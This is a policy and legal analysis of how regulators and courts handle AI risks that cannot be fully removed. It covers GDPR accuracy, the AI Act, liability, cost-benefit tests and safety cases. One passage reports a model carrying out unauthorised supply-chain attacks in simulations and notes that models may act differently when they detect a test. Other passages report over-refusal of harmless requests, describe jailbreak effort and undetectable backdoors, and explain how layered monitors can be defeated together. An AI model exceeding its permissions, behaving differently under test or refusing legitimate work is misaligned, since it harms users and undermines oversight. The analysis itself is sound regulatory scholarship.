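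## What do regulators require when a risk cannot be removed?

Regulators can set duties in advance, whereas courts examine a company's precautions after someone has sued. European regulators have also had to respond to the claim that a duty is technically impossible to fulfil. In May 2024, the ChatGPT taskforce of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, wrote that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance" (quoted in The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*).

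The taskforce was applying the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Taken literally, its sentence turns every duty in that law into a duty of result. But these were preliminary views, which iTnews Asia's *OpenAI's ChatGPT fails to meet EU data accuracy standards* describes as a "common denominator" among national authorities that were still investigating. The GDPR's rule on accuracy is also less strict than the sentence suggests.

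### What "every reasonable step" demands

Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. An organisation that controls the data must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, bearing in mind what it uses the data for. Other articles let people request correction or erasure of their data.

The words "reasonable steps" suggest a duty of conduct, and regulators outside the EU use similar language. The UK's privacy regulator tells organisations to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the personal data they hold is not incorrect or misleading (quoted in Christakis, *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR*, 2024). In *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada assessed whether OpenAI took reasonable steps to make its information about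 people as accurate as its purposes required.

The accuracy rule requires only reasonable steps, so it can't require a step that nobody can take. This is consistent with the taskforce's sentence if impossibility excuses a developer from a particular step but not from the whole duty. The rule allows two ways of dealing with false data. A developer that can't correct a false date of birth may still be able to stop its chatbot from stating one. If it can do neither, it can withdraw the service, though that would be drastic.

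Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* reports that the EDPB's taskforce also expected OpenAI to take appropriate measures both when deciding how to process data and during the processing itself. This supports the reading that the duty already applies when a company chooses a design whose mistakes it won't be able to correct.

The taskforce also gave warnings less weight than the judge in *Walters* did. It welcomed them for helping to keep users from misreading ChatGPT's output, but found them "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle" because people are likely to believe what ChatGPT tells them about other people, whether or not it is true. The law firm Ashurst reads the report as calling for both technical measures to prevent or correct false output and information about the system's limited reliability.

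### A birth date and a murder

Two complaints by noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, tested the accuracy rule. It filed the first in Austria in April 2024 because ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for a public figure, presumably noyb's founder, Max Schrems. According to noyb, as quoted by Christakis, OpenAI replied that it could keep the wrong date from appearing only by blocking all information about him. OpenAI argued that, because he is a public figure, this would violate its freedom to inform and the public's right to be informed.

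OpenAI's reply combines a technical claim with a legal one. The technical claim was that it had no filter precise enough to withhold only the date. That is an engineering difficulty, since Kalai and colleagues' theorem doesn't prevent an assistant from declining to give one date. The legal claim is stronger, because suppressing everything about a politician over one wrong date would do more harm than the error, so it might not be a reasonable step even though it is possible.

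The balance is different in the second complaint, which noyb filed in Norway in March 2025. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his three children, tried to kill the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that the answer also included his real home town and the correct number, genders and ages of his children. Holmen is not a public figure, so the public would lose little if OpenAI blocked his name altogether.

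The false story had disappeared by the time noyb complained, which noyb attributed to ChatGPT now searching the web for Holmen's name. Web search had therefore stopped a false output that OpenAI said it could not stop by correcting the model. But noyb suspects that the data behind the story remains in the model, so the story could return if a search fails or someone uses the model without search. It has asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output and to fine-tune the model (train it further) to stop such errors.

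Neither complaint has led to a published decision. Both have gone to the Irish regulator, because OpenAI now has its EU base in Ireland. The last entry in noyb's log of the Austrian case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, dates from January 2025, when the Irish authority assigned the complaint to a unit for handling. Noyb's log of the Norwegian case ends in June 2025. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) argues that rights to correction and erasure may protect people better than libel law, which focuses on damages rather than on preventing the next falsehood. The rights have that advantage only if someone enforces them while the falsehood is still circulating.

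### Correcting the model or correcting its answers

A developer's ability to correct personal data depends partly on whether the duty covers the model alone or the whole system. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model by itself contains no personal data, because training turns text into numerical relationships between fragments of words and leaves no record of a person to look up and amend. On this view people have no rights over the model, but they do have rights over the output of the whole system, which includes filters and any sources it retrieves.

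Christakis welcomes this approach. He argues that the drafters of the accuracy rule had stored records in mind, and that applying the rule to a model in the same way may be neither feasible nor appropriate. Critics reply that a model that reliably produces someone's date of birth must contain that date in some form. Christakis reports that other regulators favour deciding case by case.

For someone in Holmen's position, the dispute matters less than it seems. He wants to stop people from reading the false claim that he is a murderer, and a filter on the output can do that without anyone finding the relevant numbers in the model. The Hamburg approach therefore replaces a duty developers may be unable to fulfil with one they mostly can. It works less well when one company builds a model and another runs it. For example, a developer that has published its model's weights can't make every company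 that runs the model install a filter. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) points out that most research on these rights ignores the supply chains through which models pass.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, restricted ChatGPT in March 2023 and then, a year before the taskforce reported, set conditions for lifting the restriction. According to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), one condition was a tool that let people have false data about them corrected or, if the state of the art made correction impossible, erased. OpenAI first replied that it was still researching correction. In November 2023 it explained that it corrects errors where it can, for example by fine-tuning, and otherwise keeps the person's information out of the output entirely.

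People can still ask OpenAI to stop inaccurate personal information from appearing in ChatGPT's answers, according to the company's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* reports that the taskforce noticed OpenAI steering people towards erasure when correction is too difficult. Erasure is a reasonable fallback, but a poor substitute for someone who wants ChatGPT to give accurate information about her, such as a doctor whose patients look her up. In a copy of its terms kept by ConductAtlas, OpenAI promises to consider requests in light of the law "and the technical capabilities" of its models. If the taskforce is right, a person gets a remedy whatever those capabilities are, though they can determine which one.

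### The Italian fine and its annulment

In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million over the launch of ChatGPT. The fine was for failing to report a data breach to the Garante, training models without first identifying a legal basis, giving people too little information, having no age checks, and not running a public information campaign that the Garante had ordered. False output was not among the infringements, although it had been one of the Garante's reasons for intervening in 2023.

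When the Garante intervened, OpenAI had no way to check new users' ages. The Garante held that the lack of a common standard for making age checks work with absolute certainty did not excuse this. As with Serbia's duty to prevent genocide, the duty applied even though no perfect safeguard existed. OpenAI later engaged Yoti, a company that can estimate a user's age from a selfie with a stated error of 1.79 years. Such a tool will let some 12-year-olds in and keep some adults out, but it is much better than no check.

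On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had authority to make it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an EU base deals mainly with the regulator of that country. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, after the Garante opened its case but before it reached a decision. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that had already ended. The judge disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, and held that the case should have moved to Ireland. She did not examine OpenAI's other objections, so she did not rule on the Garante's view of age checks.

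The ruling may leave nobody able to punish what happened at the launch. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique by legal scholars, doubts that Ireland's regulator has authority over conduct that ended before OpenAI had any base there. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) noted that the Garante might appeal, and that no other European regulator had published a final decision about the launch period. It also credited the 2023 restriction with getting OpenAI to introduce a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check within weeks.

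In a second annulment the same month, a Luxembourg court struck down a €746 million fine against Amazon for breaking the GDPR in its advertising. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the court agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but the regulator had not assessed whether Amazon was negligent, which EU case law requires before imposing a fine. A developer that can't use impossibility to deny a breach might therefore still use it to contest a fine, by showing that it did everything a careful company could. The same evidence would be less useful against an order to stop.

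### Three steps in the EU's AI Act

The drafters of the EU's AI Act expected some risks to remain. Article 9 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess people's creditworthiness, and requires their providers to manage risks throughout the system's life. Article 9(5) puts the measures in order:

1. Eliminate or reduce the risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible.
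2. Where appropriate, add measures to mitigate and control the risks that cannot be eliminated.
3. Give the businesses that use the system the information they need and, where appropriate, training.

The remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, must then be acceptable. The phrase "technically feasible" limits only the first step, so a provider that has done everything feasible and still has an unacceptable risk has not complied and can't lawfully put the system on the market. A theorem showing that a risk can't be eliminated could excuse the provider from eliminating it, but the remaining risk would still have to be acceptable.

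Article 9(3) may let providers avoid the article's duties for some risks, because it limits the whole article to risks that they can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information. Most of the theorems would not take a risk outside the article, since they rule out eliminating a type of error but not reducing it, and a risk that can only be reduced is still covered. In the SimpleQA experiment, for instance, the agreement check cut wrong answers sharply without eliminating them. The word "reasonably" makes cost relevant, so a provider is more likely to avoid the duties by arguing that a safeguard is too expensive than by citing a proof.

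Providers must also test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set beforehand, much as Amer and colleagues recommend. But Article 9 contains no figure for acceptable risk, and for most high-risk uses the provider assesses its own compliance, so a company could choose a lenient threshold and meet it easily.

Article 15 similarly requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must make the system as resilient as possible to errors and state its accuracy in the instructions. They must also take suitable measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control attacks that use poisoned training data, tampered components or deceptive inputs. This range of measures is useful given the theorems about backdoors, because a provider that can't detect a hidden backdoor by inspecting a model can still control where it gets the model and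 limit what the model can do.

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to amend the Act. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products that EU safety law already covers. DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026) calls the agreement the first real political acknowledgement that the Act had created major implementation problems. The legislators were responding to practical difficulties and costs, not to a proof that compliance was impossible.

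Separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, began to apply in August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can do this. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to decide in advance which risks they will accept, to allow a margin for uncertainty, and to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market.

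The code is stricter than transparency laws, which mainly make developers publish information. It is less strict than the bills that would let a government block a model, because the developer makes the first judgment about what is acceptable. For a risk like jailbreaking, where no filter is perfect, a signatory must show that its safeguards withstand attacks well enough.

### Approaching an objective that nobody can reach

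The three steps in Article 9(5) closely follow the EU's Machinery Directive of 2006, which requires manufacturers to remove or reduce risks by design, then install protection against risks they can't remove, and then inform users of the risks that remain. For a circular saw, this might mean a blade that stops quickly, a guard over it, and a warning about the part of the blade the guard can't cover.

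The directive's safety requirements are mandatory, but the state of the art may make some of their objectives impossible to meet. In that case, the directive requires the manufacturer to design the machine to approach those objectives "as far as possible". A regulation due to replace the directive in January 2027 keeps this rule.

This rule is the clearest legal model for a residual duty. Manufacturers must keep working toward the objective even after everyone agrees that it cannot be reached. The rule also becomes stricter as "the state of the art" advances, so a machine that came as close to the objective as possible in 2010 might fall far short today.

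AI developers could apply the model to all three kinds of "cannot". If engineers don't yet know how to reach an objective, the duty grows as they learn. If a theorem rules the objective out, developers can never reach it but can usually keep getting closer, as with an error rate that can approach zero without reaching it. The duty is least clear when the obstacle is cost. Under the directive's preamble, people applying its requirements should consider economic as well as technical factors, so a manufacturer does not have to spend without limit. But a safeguard that merely reduces profits is still possible, and a company that leaves it out has not gone as far as it could.

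A duty to reduce risk "as far as possible" is much harder to check for a general assistant than for a saw, unless a regulator says which attacks and uses the developer must test. An engineer can list most of the ways a saw can injure people, and the saw does the same thing every day. The developer of an assistant doesn't know what users will ask, and some will try to make it fail.

### Defects that nobody could discover

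The machinery rules govern what manufacturers must do before a sale, while the EU's new Product Liability Directive determines who pays if a product then causes harm. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, a question that is still unsettled in American courts.

Liability under the directive is strict. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not damage to reputation, so it would not by itself compensate Holmen for being called a murderer.

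A theorem might help the manufacturer at this first stage. If no general assistant can be free of errors, people may not be entitled to expect one that is. But their expectations also depend on how the manufacturer presents the product. A manufacturer that invites customers to hand over important work can't easily argue that they should have expected the product to fail.

The manufacturer of a defective product can defend itself by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is often called the development risk defence. The test is objective, so a company cannot rely on its own staff being unaware of a risk described in accessible research. The test also covers the period when the manufacturer still controls the product, for example through updates. A developer that runs its model on its own servers therefore has to keep up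 with new findings after release. EU countries may remove the defence in some circumstances.

Someone suing a developer could argue that a published impossibility theorem weakens this defence because it makes the risk known. The developer could reply that a theorem about undetectable backdoors establishes the defence, because if no feasible test can find the backdoor, nobody could have discovered the defect.

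An English court decided a similar dispute in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), under an earlier directive with nearly the same defence. Patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but at first had no test to show which bags were infected. The judge held that the defence covers only unknown risks, so it doesn't protect a producer who knows of a risk but can't find it in a particular item. On that reasoning, the developer's reply fails, because researchers have known since 2022 that a backdoor could escape inspection, even if nobody can tell which models have one.

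The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the blood service knew that infected bags were in circulation. The theorem shows only that a trainer could build an undetectable backdoor, not that any company sells a model with one. A court could reasonably treat that as a theoretical possibility rather than knowledge of a defect. Evidence of successful attacks on realistic models would weaken a developer's defence much more. For example, developers can test for and guard against the attack described in the research where 250 malicious documents planted a backdoor.

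For hallucination, the argument from the theorem is sound but hardly needed, because users, newspapers and the companies themselves had reported false answers long before most lawyers could have heard of Kalai and Vempala's paper. A developer's help page is better evidence that it knew of the risk than a mathematical paper about idealised models. Either way, the developer's knowledge removes only one defence. The claimant must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, although the directive lets courts presume these things in some cases where technical complexity makes them too difficult to prove.

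Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would fail in California. Developers can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and who else was at fault, so the law doesn't make them liable for everything their systems do. A developer may therefore call an expert to explain that no known method prevents every error of a certain kind. But the developer decided how much independence to give the system, and it can't use that independence as a defence.

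## How much mitigation is enough?

A duty to get as close as possible to an unreachable objective has no clear stopping point, because a developer could always run another test, add another filter or make its model decline more questions. Courts and regulators have three main ways to decide when a developer has done enough. They can compare the cost of a further precaution with the harm it would prevent, require the precaution unless its cost is wildly out of proportion to that harm, or look at what the rest of the industry does.

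### The Hand formula

In January 1944 a barge called the Anna C broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor, drifted into a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge's attendant had left 21 hours earlier without a good excuse. The judge, Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, reasoned that an owner's duty to take a precaution depends on three quantities. The owner must take it if

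B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. He held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, so it could not recover all its losses from the companies that ran the tugs.

Most precautions reduce the probability of harm without eliminating it, so their value depends on how much they reduce P. Suppose an assistant gives a billion answers a day and one in a million does harm. That is 1,000 harmful answers a day, and a measure that halves the rate prevents 500 of them. If a harmful answer costs its victims $1,000 on average, the measure prevents $500,000 of harm a day. Under the Hand formula, the developer should adopt it if it costs less than that, or a twentieth of a cent per answer.

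A second measure that halves the rate again prevents only 250 more harmful answers a day, or $250,000 of harm. If each measure costs $300,000 a day, the developer should adopt the first but not the second. The formula therefore allows mitigation to stop while 500 people a day still suffer harm. If the developer is liable only for negligence, those people bear the loss themselves.

The burden includes lost usefulness as well as money. If the first measure also made the assistant withhold one good answer in 1,000, users would lose a million good answers a day. If each is worth 50 cents, that loss would cancel the whole benefit. The value of answers lost to abstention therefore matters a great deal, and a developer might prefer retrieval where it prevents the same errors.

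The formula's main weakness is that someone has to supply the numbers, and Hand supplied none himself. For AI, the average loss may depend almost entirely on very rare events. Suppose nearly all harmful answers cost $10, but one in 100,000 contributes to a disaster that costs $50 million. Such a disaster would happen about every 100 days and would raise the average loss from $10 to about $510. A developer that had seen no disaster in its first three months might honestly estimate the value of the first measure at $5,000 a day, when the true figure was about $255,000.

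The formula also applies only to precautions that someone has identified, and Walters offered no evidence of any. It gives a dollar of the company's costs the same weight as a dollar of the victims' losses, although the company chose the risk and profits from it.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law puts more weight on the potential victims. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith interpreted a rule that required precautions "so far as is reasonably practicable". He said that a mine owner must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble it requires are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The owner has to prove this, whereas in an ordinary negligence case the victim has to prove a lack of care.

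The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, calls this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

Between these extremes, HSE has rules of thumb that go back to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The cost of a measure may be up to twice its benefit before the disproportion is gross when the risk to the public is low, and up to ten times when it is high. The table applies these factors to the measure that halves the failure rate from one in a million, and shows the highest daily cost at which the developer would still have to adopt it.

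| Average harm per failure | Hand formula | ALARP, factor of 2 | ALARP, factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| $1,000 | $500,000 | $1 million | $5 million |
| $10,000 | $5 million | $10 million | $50 million |

With a factor of 2, the developer in the earlier example would have to adopt the second measure too, since $300,000 is less than twice $250,000. But the estimate of harm matters at least as much as the choice of test, so HSE wants companies to vary their assumptions and see whether the conclusion changes, particularly when they use the figures to argue against a precaution. It does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument.

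ALARP treats the three kinds of "cannot" differently. Asquith called "reasonably practicable" a narrower term than "physically possible", so ALARP doesn't require anyone to do what a theorem or current engineering rules out. Cost is an excuse only when it is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Like the AI Act's rule on remaining risks, ALARP accepts that some harm will still occur. HSE calls this uncomfortable but inescapable, because only stopping an activity removes all its risk.

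ALARP's weakness is that it is vague. HSE has no formula for gross disproportion and reports that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to consider. British judges have also disagreed about the test. SHP Online, a health and safety magazine, reports that Lord Mance criticised it in *Baker*, a later case about employers' duties under the old Factories Act. In practice, HSE avoids most of these difficulties by checking whether a company follows recognised good practice. A new technology may have no good practice of its own, in which case HSE expects companies to follow whatever existing good practice applies and to work out from first principles whether they should do more.

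### When a whole industry lags

Comparison with industry practice has the advantage that nobody needs to estimate P or L. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, American courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, even when the standards are voluntary. In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue that voluntary frameworks, such as the one for AI risks from the US standards agency NIST, may already have legal weight for this reason.

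The danger of relying on custom is that everyone in an industry may be careless. Kierans and colleagues retell the best-known case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver and cargo was lost. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a lack of care because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo. The judge was again Hand, who in effect applied his formula 15 years before he wrote it down. He still gave custom some weight. In the Anna C case, he left open whether a barge needed an attendant at night and thought custom might settle the question.

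AI developers do not yet share a common practice for mitigation. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models for misuse involving chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a cost of $58 for the weakest model. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. These estimates assume a low-skilled attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, so an expert might spend much less.

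FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that a model should withstand using only defences that other developers already run. A developer that falls below this standard can hardly argue that nobody knows how to do better, but it can still argue that doing better costs too much. HSE's guidance gives that argument some support by warning inspectors that a precaution is not reasonable merely because a few companies have adopted it. But when the precaution reduces the risk of mass casualties and direct competitors can afford it, a developer would struggle to show that its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

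Even the best current practice may be too weak, as the radio case shows. The expert evidence in *Walters* compared OpenAI with its rivals but did not establish that any of them was careful enough.

### What a clean test record proves

All three tests need some measure of how often a system fails. Suppose a developer tries n randomly chosen inputs and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. It falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So the developer can say with 95% confidence that

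p ≤ 3/n, approximately.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. At a billion answers a day, that would allow three million failures a day. To support a claim that at most one answer in a million fails, the developer needs three million tests without a failure. If a person needs a minute to check each answer, checking them all takes 50,000 hours. Software can check faster, but if it detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n, where n is the number of tests.

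To have a good chance of passing, the system also has to be much better than the claim. If its true failure rate is exactly one in a million, it will pass three million tests without a failure only 5% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, it needs a failure rate of about one in 58 million. A developer can use a slightly different formula that allows some failures, but this requires even more tests.

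The calculation assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. An adversary breaks this assumption by choosing inputs because they cause failures. Three million random prompts might not include a working jailbreak, but someone who finds one can reuse and share it, so the failure rate among the people who use it may be close to 100%. Adversaries can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed is about 63%. In one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI therefore counts a model as successful only if it withstands every attempt in a series.

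Inputs also change without any adversary. Users find new uses, developers connect new tools, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. In OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-6 Astra never attacked anything outside its task. Later that month AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two results are compatible because the tests put the model in different situations, so repeating OpenAI's test, however many times, would not have revealed what AISI found.

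### How much effort an attack takes

Against an adversary, the amount of work a successful attack takes is a more informative measure. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed about 10 minutes to defeat the biological misuse safeguards of the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one, roughly 40 times as long. They expect a novice would need far longer. But they found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested.

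More recently, in spring 2026, AISI spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse of GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking how well the final version worked. The seven-hour figure is for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, so the six-hour figure for cyber misuse does not show that progress has stopped.

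In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests but about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Davies also says that attackers become more sophisticated whenever defences improve. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of human work may soon be a poor guide to how much effort an attack takes.

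AISI found that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much developers invest in them, and hardly at all on the model's capability. In data from a public contest, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. This matters for the law because much of the gap between strong and weak safeguards reflects what companies choose to spend. FAR.AI goes further and calls security "a choice, not a limit of technology". That is fair for a developer that lags behind its rivals on security, but nobody has yet shown how to build a safeguard that AISI can't defeat.

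The improvements came largely from adding layers, such as monitors that check conversations in addition to the model's own trained refusals. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks let only 1% through if their failures are independent, but still let 10% through if the same attacks defeat both. OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra's biology refusals separately from the classifiers that monitor the model, to make the two less likely to fail together.

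In OpenAI's deliberately difficult workplace tests, instructions about when to ask the user for approval cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. The same instructions cut Astra's rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%, because Astra already avoided most of these mistakes. A layer of mitigation that is clearly worthwhile for one model may therefore add little to the next.

Stronger safeguards can also block more harmless requests. SecureBio, an outside tester, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biological requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol. But the share of harmless requests it wrongly refused rose from 1% to 4.7%. Some of those requests presumably come from researchers working on vaccines or treatments, and a proper calculation of B would include what they lose.

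OpenAI also reports that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $400,000, less than the harm the first measure in the worked example would prevent in a day. Such testing would be hard to call unreasonably expensive for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

### Who should set the level?

At present, developers mostly set the acceptable level themselves. Twenty companies have agreed to publish safety policies for their most capable models, and METR counted twelve that had published one by December 2025. Developers know their systems best, and without their measurements nobody could apply any of the three tests. But they also profit from a lenient level.

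Courts are more independent than regulators. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that an industry finds it harder to influence many courts than one agency, and that courts can adapt their judgments to new technology case by case. Companies also can't rely on minimal compliance, because courts usually treat following regulations as necessary but not sufficient. However, most claims settle before judgment and the others can take years, so a developer that wants to know today whether one failure in a million is acceptable will not find the answer in a judgment.

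A regulator can give that answer in advance. HSE's method is a plausible model. HSE discusses good practice with employers, trade unions, suppliers and other experts, decides what satisfies the law, and lets companies use other methods if they can show these work at least as well. It may also consider how the public feels about a risk, which matters for AI because most of the people exposed to its risks never agreed to them. One weakness is that companies have most of the expertise and could steer the discussion toward what they already do. In October 2026 AISI set out the technical practices it considers most urgent and said it would develop them with industry. AISI is a research body, so a regulator or legislature would still have to turn these practices into requirements.

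It seems best for a public body to set the tolerated level of harm and for developers to choose how to meet it. The level should depend on the kind of harm. A rate acceptable for wrong answers about films would be far too high for dangerous advice about medicines.

### Making the case for safety

If developers choose the methods, someone has to check whether the methods work. AISI and others propose that developers write a safety case, which AISI defines as a structured argument that a system is safe "within a particular training or deployment context". The developers have to explain why their test results support that conclusion, not just list the results.

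Suppose a regulator sets a limit on the expected harm from biological misuse. A developer's safety case might divide the claim that its model stays within the limit into four parts:

- outside experts needed more than a stated number of hours to find a universal jailbreak;
- monitors usually detect an attacker before that much work is complete;
- the developer fixes a reported jailbreak within a stated number of days;
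- someone who gets a few forbidden answers is still far from being able to cause serious harm.

A reviewer can test each part separately, but the last is often the hardest to support. For example, OpenAI worries less about single harmful answers because it hypothesises that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. This is reasonable, but it is a claim about attackers, so more jailbreak tests would not confirm it.

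A safety case can make a claim weaker than a guarantee. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of the current type, so the example makes a claim about effort instead. In November 2024 AISI published a template for a different kind of argument, which tries to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Where that argument works, the strength of the safeguards hardly matters, but the argument becomes harder to make as models improve.

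A case also covers only the context it describes. A case for a chatbot would not cover the same model after the developer gives it access to email. The developer would have to show that the argument still holds.

Kierans and colleagues argue that careful developers would benefit overall from writing all this down, even though a claimant could use the document to prove that the developer knew about a danger. They cite research on nuclear security, involving judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that good records of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get.

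The greater danger is that a company writes the case to satisfy a reviewer and stops looking for problems. Kierans and colleagues describe research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formally correct procedures. Aviation rules offer some protection by requiring developers of aircraft software to keep records that outside authorities can audit. For AI, reviewers would also need access to the model so that they could run tests the developer left out.

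## What must be disclosed, and do warnings work?

Developers write safety cases for specialist reviewers. Most users see only a line below the text box stating that the model can make mistakes. But a developer that can't rule out a failure could disclose that limit, how often the system fails and on what, which safeguards are in place, and what has gone wrong since release.

A general disclaimer discloses only that the limit exists. The same wording would fit a system that errs once in ten answers and one that errs once in a million. No theorem prevents a developer from disclosing more about the system, such as its failure rate, though measuring that rate can be expensive.

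### What the law requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give the businesses that use it instructions stating how accurate the system is, which metrics the provider used, and which foreseeable circumstances could make it less accurate. The instructions must also describe the measures for human oversight. Because they go to the business, a job applicant whom the system rejects may never see them. Like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, this one does not apply yet.

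California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The law therefore doesn't require anyone to publish a hallucination rate. Even for catastrophic risks, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

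The duty to comply with the framework turns a company's voluntary promises into legal obligations. In an early test reported by Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a model with "high" cybersecurity risk without the safeguards against misalignment that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this. But the duty also gives a company that expects such complaints a reason to make its next framework vaguer.

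New York's RAISE Act requires nearly the same frameworks and reports as California's law (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. People harmed by a violation can't sue under the New York law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and by mid-November the state had opened registration for large developers and announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

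| Rule | Failure rates | Safeguards | Incidents | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Accuracy figures for business users | Human oversight measures | Not covered by this article | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| SB 53 (California) | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Published framework | Confidential report within 15 days | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Published framework | Confidential report within 72 hours | Applies from 1 January 2027 |

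Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### The incident that nobody had to report

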